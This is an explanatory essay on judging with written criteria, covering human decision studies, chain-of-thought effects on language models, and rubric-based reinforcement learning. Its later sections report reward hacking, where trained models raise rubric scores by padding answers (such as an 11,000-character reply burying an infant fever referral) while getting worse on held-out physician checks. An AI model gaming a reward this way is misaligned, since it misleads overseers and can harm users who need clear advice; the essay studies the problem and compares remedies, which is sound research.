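| Failure | Would a fixed rule prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The judge trades away a must-have | Yes, if the rule makes it must-pass |
| The judge uses its own weights | Yes, but the rule's weights could also be wrong |
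| The judge invents a criterion to break a tie | Yes, but the tie remains |
| The judge does not notice that a requirement is unmet | No |
| The judge ignores what a criterion means | No |
| Wording or order changes the verdict on a criterion | No |
| Something unlisted, such as sex, affects the score on a listed criterion | No |

The rule has to be the right one. In the quarterback case, the judge erred by counting the criteria each answer met, as the simplest formula does. A must-pass rule would have rejected both answers. The developer therefore has to decide in advance what to do when every answer fails or two answers tie. Sending such cases to a person is safer than letting the judge find a reason to prefer one answer.

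The developer also needs a way to set the weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a model the request and the rubric and has it pick the more important criterion in each pair. A standard calculation turns these comparisons into weights, which code can then apply to every answer. The method uses comparisons instead of asking the model for numbers because models' numerical ratings tend to be inconsistent.

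No rule can correct a wrong verdict on an individual criterion. An employer could reject every applicant who lacks a required qualification, which would have kept the weakest software résumé off the shortlist if the model had detected what was missing. But MiniMax-M3 detected missing requirements only 26% of the time. At that rate, an applicant who lacks one required skill would get past even this strict rule about three times in four.

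## When writing out reasons makes judgment worse

The reasons a judge writes down sometimes have little connection to the verdict. Asking for reasons can also change the verdict, and in several experiments it made the verdict worse.

In most of these experiments, people or models gave reasons about a single case, not criteria to apply to every case. The results are therefore better evidence about justifying a verdict than about using a rubric, although one experiment came close to testing a rubric.

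### The jam study

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' opinions of strawberry jams with those of experts. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes the procedure. Each student tasted five jams, which trained experts had ranked from good to bad. Afterward, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about how they had chosen their university major. All the students then rated the jams.

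The jam ratings of students who had written about their majors correlated with the experts' at 0.55. For students who had analyzed their reasons, the correlation was 0.11. The earlier formula for converting correlations gives a student in the first group a roughly 69% chance of preferring the better of two jams, and a student in the second group roughly 54%.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, explain how this could happen. People often like something without knowing exactly why. When asked why, they give reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible, then adjust their opinion to fit. A person who likes a Monet painting may find it easiest to say some of the colors are unpleasant and haystacks are boring, and may end up liking it less. In lens model terms, analyzing reasons lowers G because the judge's weights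 move away from the best ones.

The study is famous but small, with about 25 students per group. With only five jams, swapping two of them can also change the rank correlation a lot. Someone who agrees with the experts except for swapping the best and worst jams gets −0.6 instead of 1.

The MIT Press Reader raises two other problems. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had given, perhaps because they expected the researchers to check for consistency. Most of them had also tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have written about whatever they still remembered. In an early version, five people gave their reasons right after each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts', but five people are too few to draw a conclusion from.

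### Rating everything

Wilson and Schooler's second experiment is more relevant to written criteria. In it, 243 students chose college courses, and the researchers compared their choices with other students' evaluations of those courses. Some participants analyzed their reasons, while others rated how much each piece of information about every course influenced them.

Both groups chose courses that agreed less with the evaluations than the control group's choices did. Rating everything did more damage than giving reasons, according to Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*

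Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people who consider many attributes find something good and something bad about every option, so the options start to look alike. Suppose course A scores 5 for teaching and course B scores 2, and both score 3 on nine less important criteria. Their averages are 3.2 and 2.9, so the courses look similar despite the 3-point gap in teaching.

A formula would still put A first. But if the nine minor scores varied at random, with a standard deviation of 1, a plain sum would put B ahead about 24% of the time. A long list of criteria can therefore make a formula rank the options wrongly too, unless the important criteria get more weight.

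The students rated how much each fact influenced them, then decided in their heads, without a formula. They did not rate how good each course was on a fixed set of criteria. The experiment gives reason to be wary of combining a long list into an overall impression, but it does not show what would have happened if someone had added up scores instead.

### Living with the choice

A student who disagrees with experts about jam is not necessarily wrong. Wilson and colleagues accepted this objection and ran an experiment in which people later judged their own choices.

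Forty-three women saw five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, two of them captioned photographs of cats. About half of the women first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Everyone then rated the posters and, unexpectedly, got to choose one to take home.

Of the 21 women who had not analyzed their reasons, 20 chose one of the two paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. The researchers phoned the women an average of 25 days later and asked whether they still had the poster, whether it was on the wall, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. On a combined measure, those who had analyzed their reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied.

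The women who had given reasons regretted their choices only later. When they picked their posters, they liked them just as much as the other women liked theirs. Wilson and colleagues think the women's original tastes gradually returned. That could explain why someone who usually preferred Monet would regret choosing a cat poster. But women who had given reasons and still chose a painting were also somewhat less satisfied than the control group, which is harder to explain this way. These subgroups are too small to support firm conclusions about either pattern.

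Knowing a subject well may protect people's judgment when they analyze their reasons. In an earlier study that Wilson and colleagues describe, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analyzing their reasons, but knowledgeable people, whose reasons tended to fit the opinions they already held, did not.

### Faces, basketball and analytic tasks

Some information is hard to put into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) describe a 1990 experiment in which people saw a face and later had to pick it out from a set. Those who described the face before choosing were worse at recognizing it. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing.

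A description such as "brown hair, round face, about forty" fits thousands of people, and someone who relies on it loses details they saw but could not name. Researchers have found similar effects with other things people perceive, but not with a spoken statement, which is already in words. Putting thoughts into words did not harm logical problem solving either.

Thinking about reasons can also make predictions worse. Thorsteinson and Withrow cite a 1999 study in which people who thought about their reasons predicted the winners of college basketball games less accurately than people who went with their gut. Differences in taste cannot explain this result, because the winner of a game, unlike the best jam, is a matter of fact.

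Giving reasons does not always hurt judgment. In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) used objective measures of quality and found that explicit reasoning made judgments worse on an "intuitive" task but better on an "analytic" one.

The finding that reasoning hurts judgment on intuitive tasks is only useful if people can tell intuitive tasks from analytic ones beforehand. If "intuitive" just means "the kind of task where reasoning hurts", the finding is true by definition. *Determinants of judgment and decision making quality* offers a way to classify tasks in advance. It uses multiplication as its analytic task, because the problem is abstract and fixed rules determine the answer, and assessing faces as its intuitive task.

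Most real judgments mix analysis and intuition. A manager who reads an applicant's test results is being fairly analytic, but the same manager may not be able to explain why they sense that the applicant will calm down an angry colleague.

Thorsteinson and Withrow found a case where writing out reasons made no difference. They showed 153 students 15 facts about each of four apartments, with four seconds per fact. Some students then wrote down reasons for and against each apartment, some just thought about them, some worked on a distracting task and some answered immediately. All four groups rated the apartments about equally well. They suggest that writing out reasons did no harm because the students saw only descriptions of the apartments. Someone who visits an apartment also gets an impression of it, which may matter a lot and be hard to put into words.

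### Unconscious thought did no better

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis claimed that people should let their unconscious make complex decisions. In his best-known experiment, people read about four fictional cars, one fact at a time in random order. Among those who then solved anagrams for a few minutes, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who spent a few minutes thinking carefully. Random guessing would also produce 25%.

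The result did not hold up. The MIT Press Reader describes a later experiment with almost 400 people that varied the difficulty of the distraction, the time available and the complexity of the decision. About 60% chose the best option whatever they did. A meta-analysis also found that earlier support for the result came from rather small studies.

The definition of "best" was questionable too, because the experimenters often gave every feature equal weight, so cupholders mattered as much as fuel economy. When researchers asked people how important each feature was to them, most people chose the option that fitted their answers, with or without conscious thought.

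The conscious thinkers in these experiments were also at an unusual disadvantage because they had to remember dozens of facts. Thorsteinson and Withrow repeated the car experiment and let one group take notes.

| Condition | Chose the best car |
|---|---|
| Careful thought with notes | 70.7% |
| Distraction | 56.8% |
| Immediate choice | 52.5% |
| Careful thought from memory | 48.6% |

The only statistically significant difference was between thinking with notes and thinking from memory, and it was barely significant (p = .047). Still, the notes probably helped because they recorded facts about the cars, whereas the jam students wrote explanations of their feelings. A judge using a rubric might do either, recording evidence (the applicant has managed six people) or explaining an impression (the applicant "seems like a leader").

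McElroy, Dickinson and Levin (2020), in *Thinking about decisions*, likewise found that more thought improved complex decisions and made no difference to simple ones. A decision's complexity alone is therefore a poor reason to stop thinking about it.

### Marking essays without a rubric

Comparative judgment is a way of marking schoolwork that avoids written criteria altogether. A marker reads two essays, picks the better one and moves on to another pair. Several markers do this many times, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each essay. In a common version, the chance that essay A beats essay B is

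P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the two scores. Essays with equal scores each win half the time, and an essay with a one-point advantage wins about 73% of the time.

Reliability is usually calculated by dividing the average error variance of the scores by their total variance, then subtracting the result from 1. If the total variance is 4 and the average error variance is 1, reliability is 0.75. High reliability suggests that the markers as a group would produce much the same order again, so reliability measures consistency, not validity.

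The figure can be too high even as a measure of consistency. To save time, some systems pair essays that have done about equally well so far. Suppose every marker flips a coin. An essay that wins its first three flips then meets another winner, and if it wins again, the model scores this as a win over a strong essay. The scores spread out, and reliability looks respectable even though the judgments were random. Pairing essays at random avoids this, as does comparing the scores from two separate groups of markers.

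To find out whether leaving out the rubric helps, researchers would need to have similar markers score the same essays with and without it, given equal time, and then compare both sets of scores with an outside reference.

### Six tasks for language models

Liu and colleagues used research on people to look for tasks where chain-of-thought makes language models less accurate. They picked six kinds of task that people do worse on when they think in words, wrote much larger versions, and tested models on them with and without instructions to reason first.

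| Task | Effect of reasoning on the models |
|---|---|
| Telling whether a "word" follows an invented grammar | Less accurate in eight of nine comparisons |
| Recognizing a face | Less accurate for all six models |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Two to four times as many rounds needed |
| Spotting a logical contradiction | Large gains for some models, small losses for others |
| Judging when water in tilted cups reaches the rim | No significant difference |
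| Choosing the best of four apartments | Mostly gains, except for a model that often failed to answer |

In the grammar task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. The paper's headline loss of 36.3 points compares GPT-4o with o1-preview, an OpenAI model with reasoning built in. These are different models, so the 23-point loss within GPT-4o is better evidence of the effect of reasoning.

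The task with exceptions shows more about how reasoning goes wrong. GPT-4o had to learn labels for ten vehicles and got feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while a unique license plate identified each vehicle. The model usually got all ten right by the second or third round when it answered directly, but was still getting about eight right after 15 rounds when it reasoned first. It had apparently settled on a rule that was easy to state and mostly correct, even though the right answers were already in its prompt.

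Telling the model firmly to match license plates removed the disadvantage. The model could reason to the right answers once it was given the right criterion, much as the judges in RubricBench did far better with human-written rubrics than with their own.

There are also plausible explanations for the tasks where reasoning hurts people but did not hurt models. People struggle to compare apartments because they can't remember all the facts, but a model has every fact in its prompt and can roughly add them up. When the gap between the top two apartments was moderate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the best one 62% of the time without reasoning and 72% with it. People in the contradiction experiment had no training in logic, while models were trained on a lot of text about it. In the cup task, people do better when they imagine tilting the cups, and the models probably had no such ability for reasoning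 to disrupt.

Human weaknesses are a useful but unreliable guide to where models will fail. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from 378 published comparisons of models with and without chain-of-thought, and none had as large an average loss as their six tasks.

Reasoning still helps on many other problems. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models chose between gambles. They almost always picked the gamble with the highest expected value when they used chain-of-thought, but without it their choices were noisy and sometimes didn't depend on the probabilities at all.

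### Newer models

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and a newer model may do better on all six tasks. Evidence from 2026 covers different tasks, and in those reasoning still sometimes does harm.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on 100 trick questions that people should find easy, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 meters away to get a boat repaired. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's overall accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. But GPT-5.4's accuracy fell 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, and Claude's fell 20 points on questions that depend on what a phrase refers to.

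Those losses amount to only a few answers each. Each category has five questions, and the reported total of 300 responses per model implies three attempts at each question, so a loss of 26.7 points would be four answers out of 15. The small overall gain is more reliable than the large swings within categories.

A model can also reach the right answer and then change to a wrong one as it keeps reasoning. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after each step and made them answer immediately, mostly on questions about images. Models reached the right answer but later changed to a wrong one on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of questions without answer options. The researchers traced most of these changes to faulty logic or misread images, and only a few to arithmetic errors.

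If the models had stopped at their first correct answer, their accuracy would have been nearly 10% higher on average. Nobody can do this in practice, because knowing when to stop requires an answer key. The calculation also counts lucky guesses as correct, although luck should matter less when questions aren't multiple choice. Cutting the reasoning short saved time but did not prevent the harmful reversals, and the models still mostly did better when they reasoned as usual than when they had to answer at once.

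Other research suggests that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarizes a study in which the best length was shorter for more capable models. But hard questions tend to lead to both longer reasoning and more wrong answers, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that limiting how much models reason about what characters in a story believe reduced some of these failures. It also found that models often started from the answer options and tried to justify one of them. They were harder to mislead when they had to work out an answer before matching it to the options. Writing criteria before reading the answers should protect a model judge in a similar way.

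According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models sometimes keep reasoning even when a prompt tells them to answer directly. A developer who compares a judge with and without reasoning should therefore check that the version without reasoning does answer directly.

### What carries over to written criteria

The students in the jam study chose their own reasons, gave them after tasting, and had no rule for turning them into a rating. Someone writing a good rubric can instead choose criteria from past cases, fix them before anyone sees the new cases, and have a formula combine the scores. The human experiments described here didn't test that procedure, so they can't show that it makes judgment worse.

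The same problem could still arise when someone writes a rubric. A rubric for jam may list chunkiness and tartness because they are easy to name, which is why the students listed them, and the mistake would then affect the score of every jam. An employer can reduce this risk by including an overall impression among the scores and later checking whether adding it predicts performance better than the other criteria alone.

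The experiments on models have a similar limit. To reason about whether a string of letters follows a grammar, a model has to discover the rules, whereas a model judge with a human-written rubric already has its criteria. Liu and colleagues' results are therefore more worrying when a judge must work out its own criteria.

### Task features that predict harm

Before asking a judge for written reasons, it helps to consider what the judgment depends on.

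| Feature of the task | Reasons may hurt | Reasons should help |
|---|---|---|
| How easily the important information fits into words | Choosing the more moving of two stories | Checking whether a report includes every required figure |
| Whether a simple rule has exceptions | Sorting unusual insurance claims by a rule of thumb | Adding up an invoice |
| How much the judge knows | A beginner explaining why one wine is better | A wine buyer explaining the same choice |
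| Where the facts are | In the judge's memory | In notes or in the prompt |

The evidence is strongest for the first two features, because experiments on both people and models support them. The evidence that knowledge protects judgment comes mainly from the study of political attitudes. Having the facts in view helped people choose cars, but other car and apartment experiments gave mixed results.

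These features can also conflict. A medical case may include dozens of test results, which are easy to write down and hard to remember. It may also include the patient's appearance, which an experienced nurse may read well without being able to describe. Writing down the test results makes sense, but asking the nurse to justify an impression of the patient before rating it could make the rating worse. The nurse can rate it first and explain it afterwards.

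Where the features give no clear answer, an employer or developer can try both methods on old cases with known outcomes. Only the cases where the methods disagree help show which is better. If they disagree on 20 out of 100 and the written reasons lead to the right verdict in 14 of those, that is still weak evidence for writing out reasons, because two equally good methods would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time.

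## When those being judged adapt to the criteria

Testing a rubric on old cases shows how well it will work on new ones only if the new ones are similar. New cases may differ once the people or models being judged can learn the criteria. Applicants prepare for the interview they expect, and training a language model on a rubric changes the model until its answers score well.

### Applicants who know what interviewers want

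Suppose an applicant for the middle-management job learns that the interviewer will ask about a dispute between colleagues and give top marks to applicants who checked later that the agreement held. The applicant may describe a real dispute and remember to include the follow-up, which makes the score more accurate, or may invent the whole story.

Maurer, Solamon and Lippstreu (2008), in *How does coaching interviewees affect the validity of a structured interview?*, studied honest coaching, which helps people concentrate on relevant content and describe it accurately. Among 146 people in public safety jobs, the interview was more valid and reliable for those who were coached than for those who weren't. But with two groups of 73, the correlations would have to differ by about 0.3 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so this is only weak evidence that honest coaching helps. The study provides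 no evidence that it hurts.

Applicants also flatter interviewers and promote themselves, which psychologists call impression management. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) combined 18 articles on it and found that interview ratings correlated at 0.24 with self-promotion and similar tactics, and at 0.17 with flattery and similar tactics. The correlations persist in structured interviews, where an earlier meta-analysis cited in the paper found values of 0.26 and 0.13.

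None of this shows that impression management lowers validity. Someone who impresses an interviewer may also impress customers, and Peck and Levashina leave open whether employers should treat the skill as a distortion or as part of the job. An employer who considers it a distortion could have one person ask the questions and another score the candidate. The correlation was 0.27 when the interviewer also gave the rating. When an observer gave it, the correlation was 0.11 and not statistically significant.

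Judgments can become less accurate when only some of the people being judged know the criteria. Suppose interview scores correlate with job performance at 0.40, and a random half of the applicants learn a trick that raises their scores by one standard deviation. The correlation drops to 0.36. If everyone learns the trick, the correlation returns to 0.40, though all the scores are inflated. This is an argument for telling every applicant the criteria. One argument against telling them is that people who can work out unaided what an interviewer wants may also be good at working out what a job requires.

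### How a rubric trains a model

An applicant might go through five interviews in a year, whereas in one training run described below, a model wrote about 150,000 answers and a judge scored every one. If the scores differ from real quality in any regular way, the model has many chances to learn the difference.

Training usually works like this:

1. The developer takes a prompt that has its own rubric, often one that another model wrote.
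2. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt, typically 8 or 16.
3. A model judge decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. A formula turns the verdicts into one reward per answer.
5. The training program adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. Then it moves on to new prompts.

The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, r = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, the same formula that merges a judge's scores. The size of the adjustment depends on how the answer compares with the others to the same prompt:

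A = (r − m) / s

where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. A positive A makes similar answers more likely.

Suppose a parent asks, "My six-week-old has a fever. Does she need a doctor tonight?" The rubric has three criteria: the answer says to get urgent care (weight 1.0), mentions fluids (0.7) and explains how to take a temperature (0.3).

| Answer | Urgent care | Fluids | Temperature | Reward r | Adjustment A |
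|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes, take her in tonight", with a short reason | Yes | No | No | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| B: a long guide to fevers, with the same advice near the end | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | +1.4 |
| C: tips on fluids and thermometers only | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | −0.7 |

Answer B gets twice the reward of A, but its advice is no better and takes the parent longer to find. Answer C gets the same reward as A without ever answering the question. After many such rounds, the model will write long guides.

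### Results against other ways of training

Rubric training can still beat the alternatives. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on part of HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations. In the rubric versions, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
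| Judge's rating with a reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer improved on the plain rating by 8.1 points, about as much as showing the judge a reference answer. Using the reference answer to write the rubric raised the gain to 12 points. The paper's headline improvement of up to 31% is a relative figure from a larger set of medical prompts, and it also compares rubrics based on reference answers with a judge given neither a rubric nor a reference answer.

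HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, which favors a model trained on rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and the main evaluation. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that avoids both problems, the relative improvement was at most 7%.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated a checklist for each of 130,000 real user requests. They had a larger model score pairs of answers on every item, and small programs also checked items such as required keywords. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring answer. For comparison, they had the same larger model score answers without a checklist, and did the same with Skywork, a reward model (a model trained on human preferences to score answers).

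| Test | Before training | Judge without checklist | Skywork | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (instructions) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (instructions) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only signal that improved all five results, and it beat the same judge without a checklist every time. But the title overstates the checklist's advantage, because Skywork did better on both general tests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

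In 2026, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared methods on seven tests of writing, dialogue, medicine and science. The standard rubric reward raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 39.2 to 45.6. The model averaged 45.0 when trained to imitate ready-made good answers, and 46.9 with the paper's own method, which groups related criteria so that an answer must meet all of them. There was a serious problem in medicine that the average doesn't show.

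### Higher scores, worse answers

The standard reward raised the model's score on HealthBench's detailed case-by-case criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a second set of criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. Physicians wrote this second set to check whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, for instance by stating an emergency referral clearly.

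One real prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the reply should not bury the referral in a long text.

Three research groups found the same kind of split:

| Model and subject | Score on the rubric | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, medicine (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | Rose from 26.6 to 32.1 | Held-out physician criteria: fell from 54.1 to 26.0 |
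| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts | Judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, science (Yang and colleagues) | The training judge's score kept rising | A stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5, then fell to about 46 |

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two causes of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the developer wanted. The first is a judge that passes answers it should fail. They trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three leading models check the judges' verdicts.

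On medical questions, the checkers unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned passes from the weak judge early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, accepting answers that met only part of a criterion, merely implied what it required, or only mentioned the right general topic.

The second cause is the rubric. The 78.4% in the table comes from training with the stronger judge. The same three judge models preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

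The rubrics' content probably explains this. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should include, and 9% was on avoiding or checking for errors. Rubric writers can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but they can't list every way it could be misleading or bloated. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that even within a rubric, scores on some dimensions fall while the total rises.

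All these independent checks relied on language models, which can be wrong. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of science comparisons, and another preferred it in 90%. The medical result is more convincing because both judges preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. In creative and practical writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, so rubric training does not always make answers worse. The models in these experiments were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

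### What the remedies achieved

**Held-out judges.** A judge not used in training can show when to stop training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model from another company grade answers every 20 steps. It cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so using it for every answer would have been expensive. In the medical run, the scores it gave peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

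Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training without a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel of checkers gave its highest score.

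**Random omission.** Yang and colleagues also tried leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would work every time. Omitting half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. The scores still declined after their peaks, but more slowly. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak of 67.5 would have given a better score than continuing to train with random omission, although choosing the peak after the fact slightly overstates the benefit of stopping early.

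**Penalties for known tricks.** Early in their work, Viswanathan and colleagues noticed that models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. They added a criterion to every checklist requiring a direct response without off-topic material, but did not report how much it helped. Gunjal and colleagues tested penalties, and their model scored 37.2% both with and without the criteria about errors to avoid. They suspect that a model writing a rubric cannot easily guess which mistakes another model will make.

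**Changes to the reward.** *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the medical criteria and tried several changes to how they were used:

| Training on medical questions | Held-out physician criteria | Case-by-case criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Standard weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
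| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall rating based on the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone was not the problem. The overall rating did as well as the most elaborate grouping, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' earlier finding that a single rating trained the best model. The conditions that void a group, such as delaying urgent care, added only about two points, less than the variation between some repeated runs.

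None of these rewards returned the model to its starting score on the physicians' criteria. Training it to imitate good answers did, with a score of 66.3, and raised the case-by-case score about as much as the best reward, but it lowered the GPQA-Diamond score by five points. Imitation had come last in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, so its results may depend heavily on the quality of the answers imitated.

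**Revising the criteria.** The remedies above cannot cover faults that first appear halfway through training. Developers could compare the model's current answers with earlier ones and add criteria for any new faults to the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues cite methods that update rubrics this way and list the approach as a next step, but they did not test it. Rewards from before and after a revision are not comparable, so the developer would still need a fixed test outside training to see whether the model had improved.

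*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training instead. This could be combined with any of the other remedies.

### Why a good rubric for judging can be a poor target

Viswanathan and colleagues found that more accurate judging does not make a signal better for training. On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, Skywork picked the winner 89.9% of the time and the checklist 80.7%. But training on Skywork's scores lowered the model's results on two of the three instruction tests, while training on checklists raised them on all three.

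One reason is that training changes the answers. Among answers from models that have never seen the rubric, those that mention the right drug are probably better overall, because a writer who knows the drug tends to know the rest. A judge can therefore use the mention as a sign of quality. Once mentioning the drug earns a reward, a model can learn to do it without learning the rest.

The judge's accuracy changes for the same reason. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria when judging medical answers from the untrained model. Training makes passing answers more common, including those the judge passes by mistake, so the judge's mistakes accumulate among the newly earned passes.

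A judging rubric can also leave out whatever the answers have in common. If both answers put the urgent advice first, a criterion about its position would not help to choose between them. But in training, that criterion may be essential, because the model can lose any good behavior that the reward does not cover.

On the other hand, a model learns nothing from a prompt if all eight of its answers get the same reward. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the medical criteria into one strict pass-or-fail verdict, about two thirds of the groups of eight had identical rewards. A strict verdict may be right for deciding whether an answer is safe to send to a patient, but a model that usually fails learns little from it.

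Developers can look for some of these weaknesses before training. The same researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the standard reward changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about one point. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

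## Whether weaker judges gain most

A weak model judge can still be inaccurate when it has a good rubric. In the training experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked far more criteria as met than a stronger judge did with the same rubric.

This counts against the popular claim that weaker judges gain most from written criteria because they have the most room to improve. Having more room to improve matters only if writing out criteria fixes whatever makes the judge weak.

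### Three reasons a judge can be weak

A manager may know what a job requires but weigh the interview heavily on Monday and barely at all on Friday. A formula would help this manager be consistent.

Another manager may be perfectly consistent but always give most of the weight to charm. A formula that copied those weights would repeat the mistake, so this manager needs better criteria.

A manager can also have a good list and a good formula but be unable to tell a real account of settling a dispute from an invented one. A better list or formula won't help much, because the scores that go into the formula are wrong.

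### What consistency is worth

The lens model equation can show how much a judge would gain from perfect consistency. If C is 0, meaning the judge has no useful insight beyond a linear rule, the equation shrinks to

r = G·Re·Rs

where G reflects the quality of the judge's weights, Re the predictability of the outcome and Rs the judge's consistency. A formula that copies the judge's weights raises Rs to 1, so the gain is

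G·Re − G·Re·Rs = G·Re·(1 − Rs)

A judge who adopted the best weights but stayed just as inconsistent would gain (1 − G)·Re·Rs. The table shows both gains for three managers, with Re at 0.7.

| Manager | G | Rs | Validity now | Gain from perfect consistency | Gain from the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good weights, inconsistent | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Good weights, consistent | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
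| Poor weights, inconsistent | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The manager with poor weights is the weakest of the three but gains only 0.08 from consistency, because the formula only applies the same poor weights more reliably. The same manager gains the most from better weights. So the popular claim that weaker judges gain most can hold for one kind of help and not for another.

If an employer replaces all three managers with the best formula, validity rises to 0.70 in every case, so the increase is necessarily largest where the manager was weakest. That doesn't show whether weak judges are good at using written criteria.

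Replacing a strong judge with a formula can also lose some of the judge's insight. Suppose the consistent manager has a C of 0.2, perhaps from noticing things about applicants that the four scores miss. This insight adds about 0.06 to the manager's validity. A formula that copies only the manager's weights loses that 0.06, which cancels out the gain from consistency.

### Experts and novices

Kaufmann and Wittmann compared the gain from replacing judges with their own formulas for 532 experts and 578 novices, most of them students. The average gain was 0.03 for experts (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10) and 0.12 for novices (0.03 to 0.20). This fits the popular claim that weaker judges gain most, although the intervals overlap.

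A bigger problem is that the two groups mostly judged different things. The experts included doctors reading patient profiles and loan officers predicting bankruptcies. More than half of the novices' average gain comes from two studies, one in which 103 students estimated marathon runners' finishing times and another in which 98 graduate students predicted grades. If those outcomes are unusually easy for a formula to predict, experts judging them might have gained just as much from using a formula.

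Only one study tested experts and novices on the same tasks. Two experts and two students forecast temperatures and rainfall, and the gain was 0.00 on all four tasks. With only four people, the study is very weak evidence either way.

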